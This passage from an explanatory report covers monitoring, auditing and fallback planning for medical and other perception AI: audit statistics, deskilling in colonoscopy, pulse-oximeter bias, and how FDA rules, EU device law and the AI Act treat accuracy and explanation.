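Input monitoring has also caught a change outside imaging. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses to choose patients for nurse follow-up. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test. According to the paper, the same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions, which suggests that this shift did little harm.

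People usually can't detect a decline in accuracy until outcomes are known, which in cancer screening can take years. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, whose positive predictive value fell over time.

### Using radiologists' reports as the truth

Radiologists' reports are available much sooner than most patient outcomes. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that compares the outputs of imaging AI with these reports, and each site's results with national figures. It covers a dozen uses, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, reported that four health systems were fully connected at the time.

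Language models extract the findings from radiology reports. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks them. These findings can contain many errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a test on reports of 29,766 head scans, in which the best language models reached an AUC of only 0.78. Those models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

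Even with perfect extraction, such a registry has the same limit as an expert panel, which can't confirm signs that its members don't see. If radiologists have begun to accept the software's mistakes, their agreement with it will rise. Luis and colleagues found a possible case of this at one trust, where the estimated chance that a reader accepted the software's output rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. It did not rise at the other trust. Without knowing the correct answers, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had become careless or had learned when the software was right.

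The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, calls for practices to monitor the performance of imaging AI and suggests tracking how often users override its output. It recommends limiting use to people who can accurately assess whether an output is true. Taken literally, this would exclude software that detects signs nobody can see. The guidance doesn't cover software inside scanners that reconstructs images.

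### Auditing the cleared cases

If nobody reads the cleared cases, someone has to examine a random sample of them. Nash and colleagues warn against relying on incident reports instead, because people typically report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

Suppose software clears 60,000 mammograms a year, and radiologists read a random 3,000 of them and find no cancer. This audit shows with 95% confidence only that the software missed a cancer in fewer than about 0.1% of the mammograms it cleared. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no cancer in 3,000 mammograms would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The software could therefore still have missed up to about 60 cancers among the 60,000.

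Such an audit is also slow to reveal a decline in performance. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,800 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 such examinations has a 40% chance of finding at least one cancer, so finding one is weak evidence of a decline. If the miss rate quadrupled, the chance would rise to 87%, and about one audit in eight would still find none.

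A programme can improve the audit by sampling more of the mammograms that only just qualified as normal, as long as it weights the results to correct for the oversampling. It can also combine results from several years, but then a recent failure has little effect on the total.

Audits work better for more common conditions. In Carter and colleagues' study, 1.5% of the patients whom the ECG software did not flag had a weak heart. If a hospital gave ultrasounds to 400 randomly chosen unflagged patients, it should find about 6 such cases, or about 12 if the rate doubled. An alarm set to sound at 11 or more cases would catch the doubling about two times in three, and would sound about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed.

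### Written rules for suspension

Hospitals should decide in advance which results will make them stop using the software. Otherwise staff can easily explain away each alarm, especially when stopping means more work. The American College of Radiology (2026) advises practices to "define stop rules", but its guidance does not provide any. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop.

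A hospital that uses ECG software to choose patients for ultrasound might write rules like these. The numbers are only examples.

| What staff check | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ECGs, run every morning | – | An output differs from the recorded one |
| ECGs processed | The weekly count is outside its usual range | The software gives no results for a day |
| ECGs rejected | The share doubles | The share quadruples |
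| ECGs flagged | The running total reaches its limit | Nobody finds the cause within two weeks |
| Ultrasounds of 400 random unflagged patients | 11 weak hearts | 14 weak hearts |
| New recorder, filter or software version | – | Until it passes the validation tests |

If the miss rate has not changed, 14 or more weak hearts would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 such audits. Software that clears patients without further tests needs stricter limits than software that only prompts an ultrasound. If only one make of recorder causes trouble, the hospital can suspend the software for that make and keep using it with the others.

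The rules should also specify who investigates and what has to happen before the software is used again. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends having a plan for going back to the previous version, and treats retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause.

If the software fails an audit, staff also have to decide which earlier patients to recheck. The problem may have begun at any time since the software last passed an audit, so they should start with the patients it cleared in that period. To find them, they need a record of each input, output and software version. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record. Staff have to keep these records for longer than the time between audits. In the British simulation, the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost one trust's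 input and output data because they tried to extract them too late.

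## Keeping a way to do without the system

Rules for suspending a system only help if people can work without it, and people can gradually lose that ability while the system runs well. Staff get worse at a task they no longer do. A hospital that trusts its ECG software may stop giving ultrasounds to patients the software doesn't flag, which saves money but also ends the only count of missed cases. An IT department may delete raw recordings to free up space. A supplier may update the software remotely, so the hospital no longer has the version it validated.

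### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Most of the evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but doctors can also see them unaided.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared their results in colonoscopies done without the software during the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

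| Period | Software | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so most of the growths the doctors missed were probably less dangerous ones.

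Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if chance had raised their rates in the first period.

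Lost skill on unaided days alone also can't easily explain the last row of the table. In 20 randomized trials, such software raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If the doctors had become careless only when it was off, their rate with it on should have been well above the earlier 28.4%, but it was slightly lower. Either something reduced detection on all days, such as the workload, the patients or less careful searching, or the software did little at these centres.

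In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for a fallback, because people can probably correct a habit faster than relearn a skill.

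### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
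|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, but not one as steep as in Poland. The result for the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

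The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, doctors would perform worst in the first days after a sudden failure, when the hospital would need them to work without the software.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared 4,712 patients from rooms with and without detection software over three years. Detection without the software did not decline. But a reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors in the rooms without software found more than twice as many invasive cancers. The reply suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The difference seems too large for distraction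 alone to explain, since invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas. The study matched patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, so sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without software.

Doctors can see adenomas, so they can keep practising the search for them. Even before there was ECG software to detect weak hearts, doctors could hardly see the sign it detects. The skills at risk with this software are deciding from symptoms and an examination who needs an ultrasound, and performing the ultrasound well.

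### When acting on an alarm hides whether it was right

A factory can lose the evidence that its system works by acting on the system's predictions. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 parts as likely to fail, and 80 of those would fail if left in place. If the factory replaces all 100, it never sees those 80 failures and can't tell how many of the flags were correct.

| | Would have failed if left in place | Failures on record |
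|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged parts, all replaced | 80 | 0 |
| 900 unflagged parts | 10 | 10 |

The records show 100 alarms followed by no failures, so every alarm looks false. The software's sensitivity is 80 of 90, or 89%, but calculating it from the records gives 0 of 10. If the factory retrained the software on these records, the software would learn that its own warning signs predict safety. The records for the flagged parts would also look the same if none of those parts would have failed, so they aren't evidence for or against the software.

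The simplest remedy is to examine the removed parts. An engineer can cut them open, or run them on a test rig until they fail. A crack shows that a part was damaged but not that it would have failed before the next inspection, so the engineer should decide beforehand what counts as a correct alarm. Mixing in some unflagged parts, without telling the engineer which they are, makes the judgement fairer. An implanted defibrillator provides similar evidence because it records the dangerous rhythms it treats. But some of those rhythms would have stopped on their own, so a recorded shock does not prove that the patient would have died without it.

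A company with ten plants can also run the software at all of them from the start, but begin showing staff its output at a few plants at a time, in random order. The company can learn how often the alarms are right from the share of flagged parts that fail at the plants still waiting. It can also compare failures at plants with and without the alarms during the same months. The Polish study had no such comparison, so it could not separate the effect of the software from that of the change in workload.

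Where a failure would cost little and hurt no one, the factory can leave a random 20 of the 100 flagged parts in place. If about 16 fail, as expected, the share of correct alarms is probably between roughly 56% and 94%. Where a failure could kill someone, the factory can choose at random between two safe responses, such as replacing the part now or inspecting it daily. In medicine, researchers can randomise whether doctors see the output, as the EAGLE trial did, and this is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether acting on the output helps patients.

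### The pulse oximeter

Hospitals have relied for decades on pulse oximeters, whose readings nobody can check by looking. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. It uses these measurements to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Physics explains why the absorption changes with oxygen, but makers work out the conversion to a percentage from tests on volunteers whose arterial blood they also measure. Skin pigment absorbs light too, so a conversion based mostly on light-skinned volunteers can be wrong for people with darker skin.

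*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken from the same patients within minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which doctors usually find acceptable, the arterial test showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Doctors order arterial tests mainly for very ill patients, so the percentages may differ for other people who wear an oximeter.

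This was not a new problem. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites an article in a JAMA journal which says that the first reports appeared nearly 40 years ago. An accuracy figure for all volunteers together can easily hide it. The usual limit is a root-mean-square error of 3 percentage points, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose this error is 4 points for people with dark skin, who provide 15% of the measurements, and 1.5 points for everyone else. Then

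overall error = √(0.15 × 4² + 0.85 × 1.5²) = 2.1 points

and the device passes comfortably, although it would fail if the makers tested it only on people with dark skin.

In 2013 the FDA recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a study of the agency's clearance summaries found that only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. In January 2025 the agency proposed new recommendations on testing and labelling in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025). They are not binding and were still a draft in April 2026. Makers who can show that an existing device works comparably across skin tones may update its label, and the FDA generally intends to review such updates within 30 days. In July 2026 Philips (2026) announced clearance of a new sensor. Philips says the sensor's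 accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin.

Sjoding and colleagues could measure the error because hospitals still tested arterial blood and kept both results. If the oximeter had replaced the blood test, a patient with dangerously low oxygen and a normal reading would have been very hard to recognise. But a correction also required someone to compare the two results by patient group. A hospital that keeps a second test should therefore schedule that comparison.

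### The pressure to rely on the machine

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that American malpractice law could make hospitals give up their alternatives to diagnostic software. A doctor is negligent if their treatment falls below the accepted standard of care. The three expect courts to treat using the software as part of that standard once it is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease. A hospital without the software could then lose a lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who overruled the software would also take a serious legal risk, because the software is more likely to be right.

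If hospitals relied on software for diagnosis, they would need fewer specialists, and fewer young doctors would train. But software developers would still need people to produce much of the training data, especially when a new kind of sensor appears. If doctors consistently acted on a wrong diagnosis from the software, there might also be no data to suggest a better one. Froomkin and colleagues therefore propose that the standard of care should require meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive and that society's interest in keeping human judgement can conflict with a patient's interest in getting the best result.

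Their proposal is better suited to software that detects visible signs than to software that detects invisible ones. EchoNext's developers did not need cardiologists to label ECGs, because the labels came from ultrasounds. In such a case, a hospital has to preserve its ultrasound service and keep scanning some unflagged patients, or the next training set will contain almost none of the cases that the software misses. Requiring a doctor to take part would not achieve this if the doctor only approves or vetoes flags without further evidence.

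Refusing a better system can also lead to deaths. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI software and 46.6% without it. Removing more adenomas may prevent some cancers. But according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional adenomas found with such software are tiny, and no randomized trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

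Keeping doctors in practice has a similar cost. Suppose a clinic switches off its colonoscopy software for 10% of patients. With the average benefit of 8.1 points, it will find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Suppose also that this practice completely prevents a 6-point drop in unaided detection. The clinic then comes out ahead only if the software is unavailable for more than

0.10 × 8.1 ÷ 6 = 13.5%

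of its colonoscopies, or about one day in seven. If 1% of patients were enough for practice, the break-even point would be about five days a year, but nobody knows how much practice doctors need. Practising on recorded examinations costs patients nothing, so a clinic should probably do most of it that way and use live sessions mainly to measure whether it works.

### What a workable fallback needs

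Doing without the system first requires people who have kept up the skills to work without it. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say that losing a skill is not always harmful, since doctors may use the time for other parts of the job. They want hospitals to hold planned sessions without the software, to preserve the skills needed when it is absent or wrong, and to audit performance with and without it separately. Nobody has shown that such sessions work, and Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

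The second is an alternative test with enough capacity. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a programme left those unread and had one radiologist read each of the rest, 1,000 examinations would require about 430 readings. Going back to two readers for every examination would require 2,000. A programme that has cut its staff to match the lower workload cannot return to full human reading within a week. It should know how many examinations it could read without the software and which women would have to wait.

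If a hospital lost its ECG software, it could use a simpler model to decide which patients get scarce ultrasound scans first. Hughes and colleagues tested one that uses five ordinary ECG measurements and is simple enough for a spreadsheet. The hospital would need to validate the model on its own patients beforehand, and the model would not help if the ECG recorder were faulty.

The hospital also needs the raw data, in the form the software received, and the right to keep using the old version for a while after an update. It can then run both versions on the same stored ECGs. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000, only those 300 can help determine which version is more accurate, because on the others both are right or both are wrong. Recent ultrasounds may already settle some of the disagreements, and staff can invite a random sample of the remaining patients for a scan. The hospital needs to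 negotiate for all this, and for advance notice of every update, before signing the contract.

Finally, staff should rehearse working without the system. On a planned day, the hospital switches it off and records how long staff take to change over, how many patients the alternative test can handle and how long the others wait. Some rehearsals should assume that other hospital systems have failed too. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives cyber-attacks as one reason AI support might suddenly disappear. An attack on the hospital's network could also block access to the ultrasound images, the stored ECGs and the spreadsheet, so staff need a printed copy of the plan and a way to work from paper.

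## What regulators require

As of December 2026, American and European product law requires a company to show that a perception system works for a stated purpose before selling it, but not to explain how the system reaches its answers. Duties to explain exist, but they apply to particular decisions or help determine whether software counts as a medical device.

A good test of each set of rules is software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that radiologists judged clear.

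### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress decided that some software for health professionals is not a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The exemption is in section 360j(o) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
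2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The mammogram software fails the first condition, as does any software that reads an ECG trace or a CT scan, even if it explains its output. A doctor's ability to check the reasoning can therefore help a maker avoid FDA review, but software can pass the review without it.

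The FDA can also end the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's output.

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four conditions. The agency interprets "pattern" as repeated measurements. Five successive intervals between heartbeats are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if it only recommends a follow-up test. Exempt software may use medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or a radiologist's written report.

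This distinction can favour a simple model over a more accurate one. Hughes and colleagues' simplest ECG model uses five ordinary measurements, while their most accurate one, a neural network, reads the raw trace. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses measurements from an ECG report, and the agency counts it as a device only because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. Of the two models' makers, only the maker of the five-measurement model could therefore argue that its model meets the first condition.

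Two other examples are breast screening programs that do not analyze the mammogram itself. The first, which can be exempt, uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 gene status to suggest more frequent mammograms or an extra ultrasound. The second uses her medical record, including the latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA treats this second program as a device because doctors are not told exactly which information it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables mattered most.

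Exempt software can still depend on a score that nobody can explain. The FDA generally accepts the result of a legally marketed device as medical information if the device is used as labelled. A second program could take the five-year cancer score, add family history and list an MRI scan among the options. If it showed its inputs and rules, it might be exempt. The doctor could check how the second program got from a score of 8% to the scan, but not how the first program arrived at 8%.

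### The January 2026 guidance and its correction

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the older version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment on the revision, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

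Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options still fails the third condition. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The FDA also changed its reasoning about software for urgent decisions, which failed the third condition under the 2022 guidance. The 6 January version dropped most of that language but kept it in at least one place, which the National Law Review called a possible oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance and deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier change.

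The correction mainly changed the stated reason for not exempting software for urgent decisions. This software is still not exempt, because it fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The rule depends on how much time the doctor has to review the prediction before acting, even though a hospital would find out much sooner whether the 24-hour prediction was right.

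The guidance is not binding, but the condition about images and signals is part of the statute. The FDA therefore cannot remove the condition by rewriting the guidance, although it can choose not to enforce the rules for some devices.

### What the FDA expects of an AI device

The U.S. Code sorts medical devices into classes by the controls needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness for the patients and conditions of use listed in the labelling, and weighs the probable benefit against the probable harm. A maker can meet this standard without knowing why the signal its software relies on predicts disease.

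Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an earlier product. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA sets requirements that later products of the same type must also meet. Clairity Breast took this route.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence and labelling it wants for AI devices. Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the training and test data, keep the two separate, and report performance for relevant groups of patients and types of equipment. The labelling should state what input the software needs, what its output means, how well it performed and where it may fail. For the mammogram score, the labelling should include how many women with a given score developed cancer and which makes of machine took the images.

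Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on 7 January 2026. That guidance had recommended evidence that the output is associated with the condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the results are clinically meaningful in the intended use. The statutory standard did not change. The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

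Device makers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let them submit a *predetermined change control plan* instead. The maker describes the planned changes, specifies the tests and the results needed to pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release each planned change without another review once it passes the tests.

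Suppose the maker of the mammogram score plans to support a new make of machine. It could promise to release the update only if the AUC on that machine is at most 0.02 lower than before and the predicted risks still match the number of cancers. But nobody will have five-year outcomes for a newly installed machine, so the plan might instead compare scores from women who have had mammograms on both machines within a short time. Agreement between those scores would be weaker evidence than cancer outcomes.

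Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals have reporting duties too. These reports are a poor way to detect errors in a cancer risk score, because some women with correct low scores will still develop cancer. The FDA can require follow-up studies of a particular device, but American law has no general requirement to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy.

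### The European rules that already apply

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. The software belongs in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. The mammogram score would probably be in Class IIa or IIb, depending on what doctors are meant to do with it.

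The maker has to provide clinical evidence for the intended purpose. European guidance from 2020 calls for the same three kinds of evidence as the guidance the FDA withdrew. The maker can use outcome data to show that the score is associated with later cancer, and doesn't have to identify a biological mechanism.

European law goes further than American law on monitoring. Makers must actively collect data on devices in use and update their assessment of benefits and risks. They must write a safety report at least every year for Class IIb devices and at least every two years for Class IIa devices. They must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents if these could change the balance of benefit and risk. A maker that follows up enough women could use this process to detect a score that has become inaccurate.

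Doctors may see little of this evidence. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. In the United States, the FDA publishes summaries for many lower-risk devices, including those it clears as equivalent to an earlier product.

### Four articles of the AI Act

The AI Act, which EUR-Lex lists as in force, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A system's provider is usually its maker, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. The table shows the four articles most relevant to explanation and accuracy.

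| Article | What it requires | Who must comply | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it properly; instructions state accuracy, risks and limits | Provider | Covered if high-risk |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Provider, by design | Covered if high-risk |
| 15 | Suitable accuracy, resistance to faults and cyber-attacks | Provider | Covered if high-risk |
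| 86 | An affected person can get an explanation of a decision | Deployer | Covered only if also listed in Annex III |

Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some public services. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, so the mammogram score would count as high-risk.

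Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explainable product, but a user can interpret an output without knowing how the software produced it. A doctor can interpret a score of 8% by knowing which women it applies to, over what period, and how often women with that score developed cancer. The instructions have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". This most naturally means that a maker can comply without such features, but no court has settled the question.

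Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It does not require them to be able to see the sign the machine detected. A hospital could therefore let a doctor override an AI system's mammogram score without giving the doctor any good grounds for doing so.

Article 15 requires makers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions but sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. A suitable level depends on the system's purpose, so the maker of a rule-out product should have to show more than the maker of software that only prompts a second test.

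### The new dates and exceptions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It changed when and where some of these four articles apply, but did not rewrite them. Articles 13 to 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

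A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Makers can keep selling more units of the same model, which gives them a reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the design unchanged. A system meant for use by public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public screening programmes.

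Some duties may not apply to medical devices even after the later dates. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the duties under Articles 9 to 15 for products covered by those laws.

The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near qualifies, but software that a factory uses only to reject casings with cosmetic scratches doesn't. A separate program that looks for cracks during a periodic inspection may not be a component of the inspected product, though other rules, such as those on inspections at nuclear plants, could still apply to it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on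 the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the AI Act for now. The Commission proposed a similar arrangement for them in December 2025, but the July amendments did not include it.

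Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most uses listed in Annex III, but not to safety components of critical infrastructure.

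The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who asks for an explanation before then may be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

The mammogram score does not fall under Article 86 merely because it is a medical device. However, Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If a maker sold the score to a public programme for deciding which women may have a yearly MRI, a woman who was refused could argue that she has a right to an explanation. The programme might tell her that her score was 3%, the threshold was 8%, and no doctor changed the result. It would not necessarily have to tell her why her mammogram scored 3%.

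### Aviation and road vehicles

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists aviation equipment among the products with the August 2028 deadline. But the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aviation to aviation law. The July amendments require the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aviation.

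The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than medical regulators in separating proof of performance from explanation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls proof of performance *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. They then test the trained model on new data, and test it again on the aircraft's hardware, because converting it to run there can change its behaviour.

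EASA treats explainability as a separate subject with two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to determine why a system behaved as it did. Pilots need information they can use in the time available. A system that finds the runway with a camera could outline it on a display, so the pilot can compare the outline with the view outside. EASA accepts that developers may be unable to explain a model fully. In that case, it expects other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk. In November 2025 it published a proposal to turn this approach into more formal guidance.

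Under EASA's approach, the maker of the mammogram score would have to show that its data covered every age group, breast density and make of machine in the intended use. It would also have to give doctors an explanation suited to their task. An outline would not be enough, because the doctor has no independent view to check it against. It would be more useful to tell the doctor that the test data did not include the machine used for the woman's scan.

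Road vehicle standards treat perception mainly as a safety problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. Developers must look for such situations, reduce the risk from known ones, and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. In 2024 ISO added a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which calls for a structured safety argument covering the data, the model and its monitoring. These standards do not require passengers to understand how the car recognises a pedestrian.

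Counting alone is rarely enough for such an argument. Suppose a company claims that its car dangerously fails to detect a pedestrian less than once in 10 million kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 30 million kilometres without such a failure, because

e^(−30/10) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

A developer that changed the software after a road test would have to repeat the test or argue that the old evidence still applies. Developers therefore also use test tracks, simulations and recorded scenes.

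ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For fully automated vehicles, EU approval authorities examine the maker's safety case and run tests. American makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the regulator can investigate defects and order recalls. If ISO 21448 applied to the mammogram score, the maker would have to search for groups of women for whom the software works badly even though it has no fault, which is close to testing for shortcuts.

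### What a doctor or patient can demand

The table applies the current and coming rules to the mammogram score.

| Rules | What the maker must show | Who checks | What a doctor can demand | What the woman can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American device law | The score is safe and effective for its stated use | FDA | The labelling | No explanation of the score |
| EU device law | Clinical evidence supports the stated purpose | Notified body | The instructions | No explanation of the score |
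| AI Act, from August 2028 | Accuracy, human oversight and an interpretable output as well | Notified body | Instructions for interpreting the score | An explanation only if Article 86 covers the decision |

None of these rules gives a doctor a general right to the training data, the model's weights or results for each test site. A hospital has to ask for them before it buys the software, and it can refuse to buy from a maker that does not provide them.

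In the United States, the woman can also generally get a copy of the score if it is part of the records the hospital uses for her care. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her obtain the personal data the hospital holds about her. If an automated decision significantly affects her, she is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The GDPR's strongest rules apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. They probably don't cover a doctor who considers the score along with family history and then recommends an MRI. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a screening programme that offers an MRI to every woman who scores above 8%, and to nobody else, could fall under these rules even if a doctor signs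 each letter.

In a 2025 case about a phone contract, the court ruled that the person is entitled to a clear account of how the company used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a credit company could tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to a better score. For a mammogram, the different data would be different pixels, and the hospital and the maker may both be unable to describe the difference in words. The hospital could still tell the woman which threshold it used and how many women with scores like hers developed cancer, but no court has yet decided whether that would be enough.
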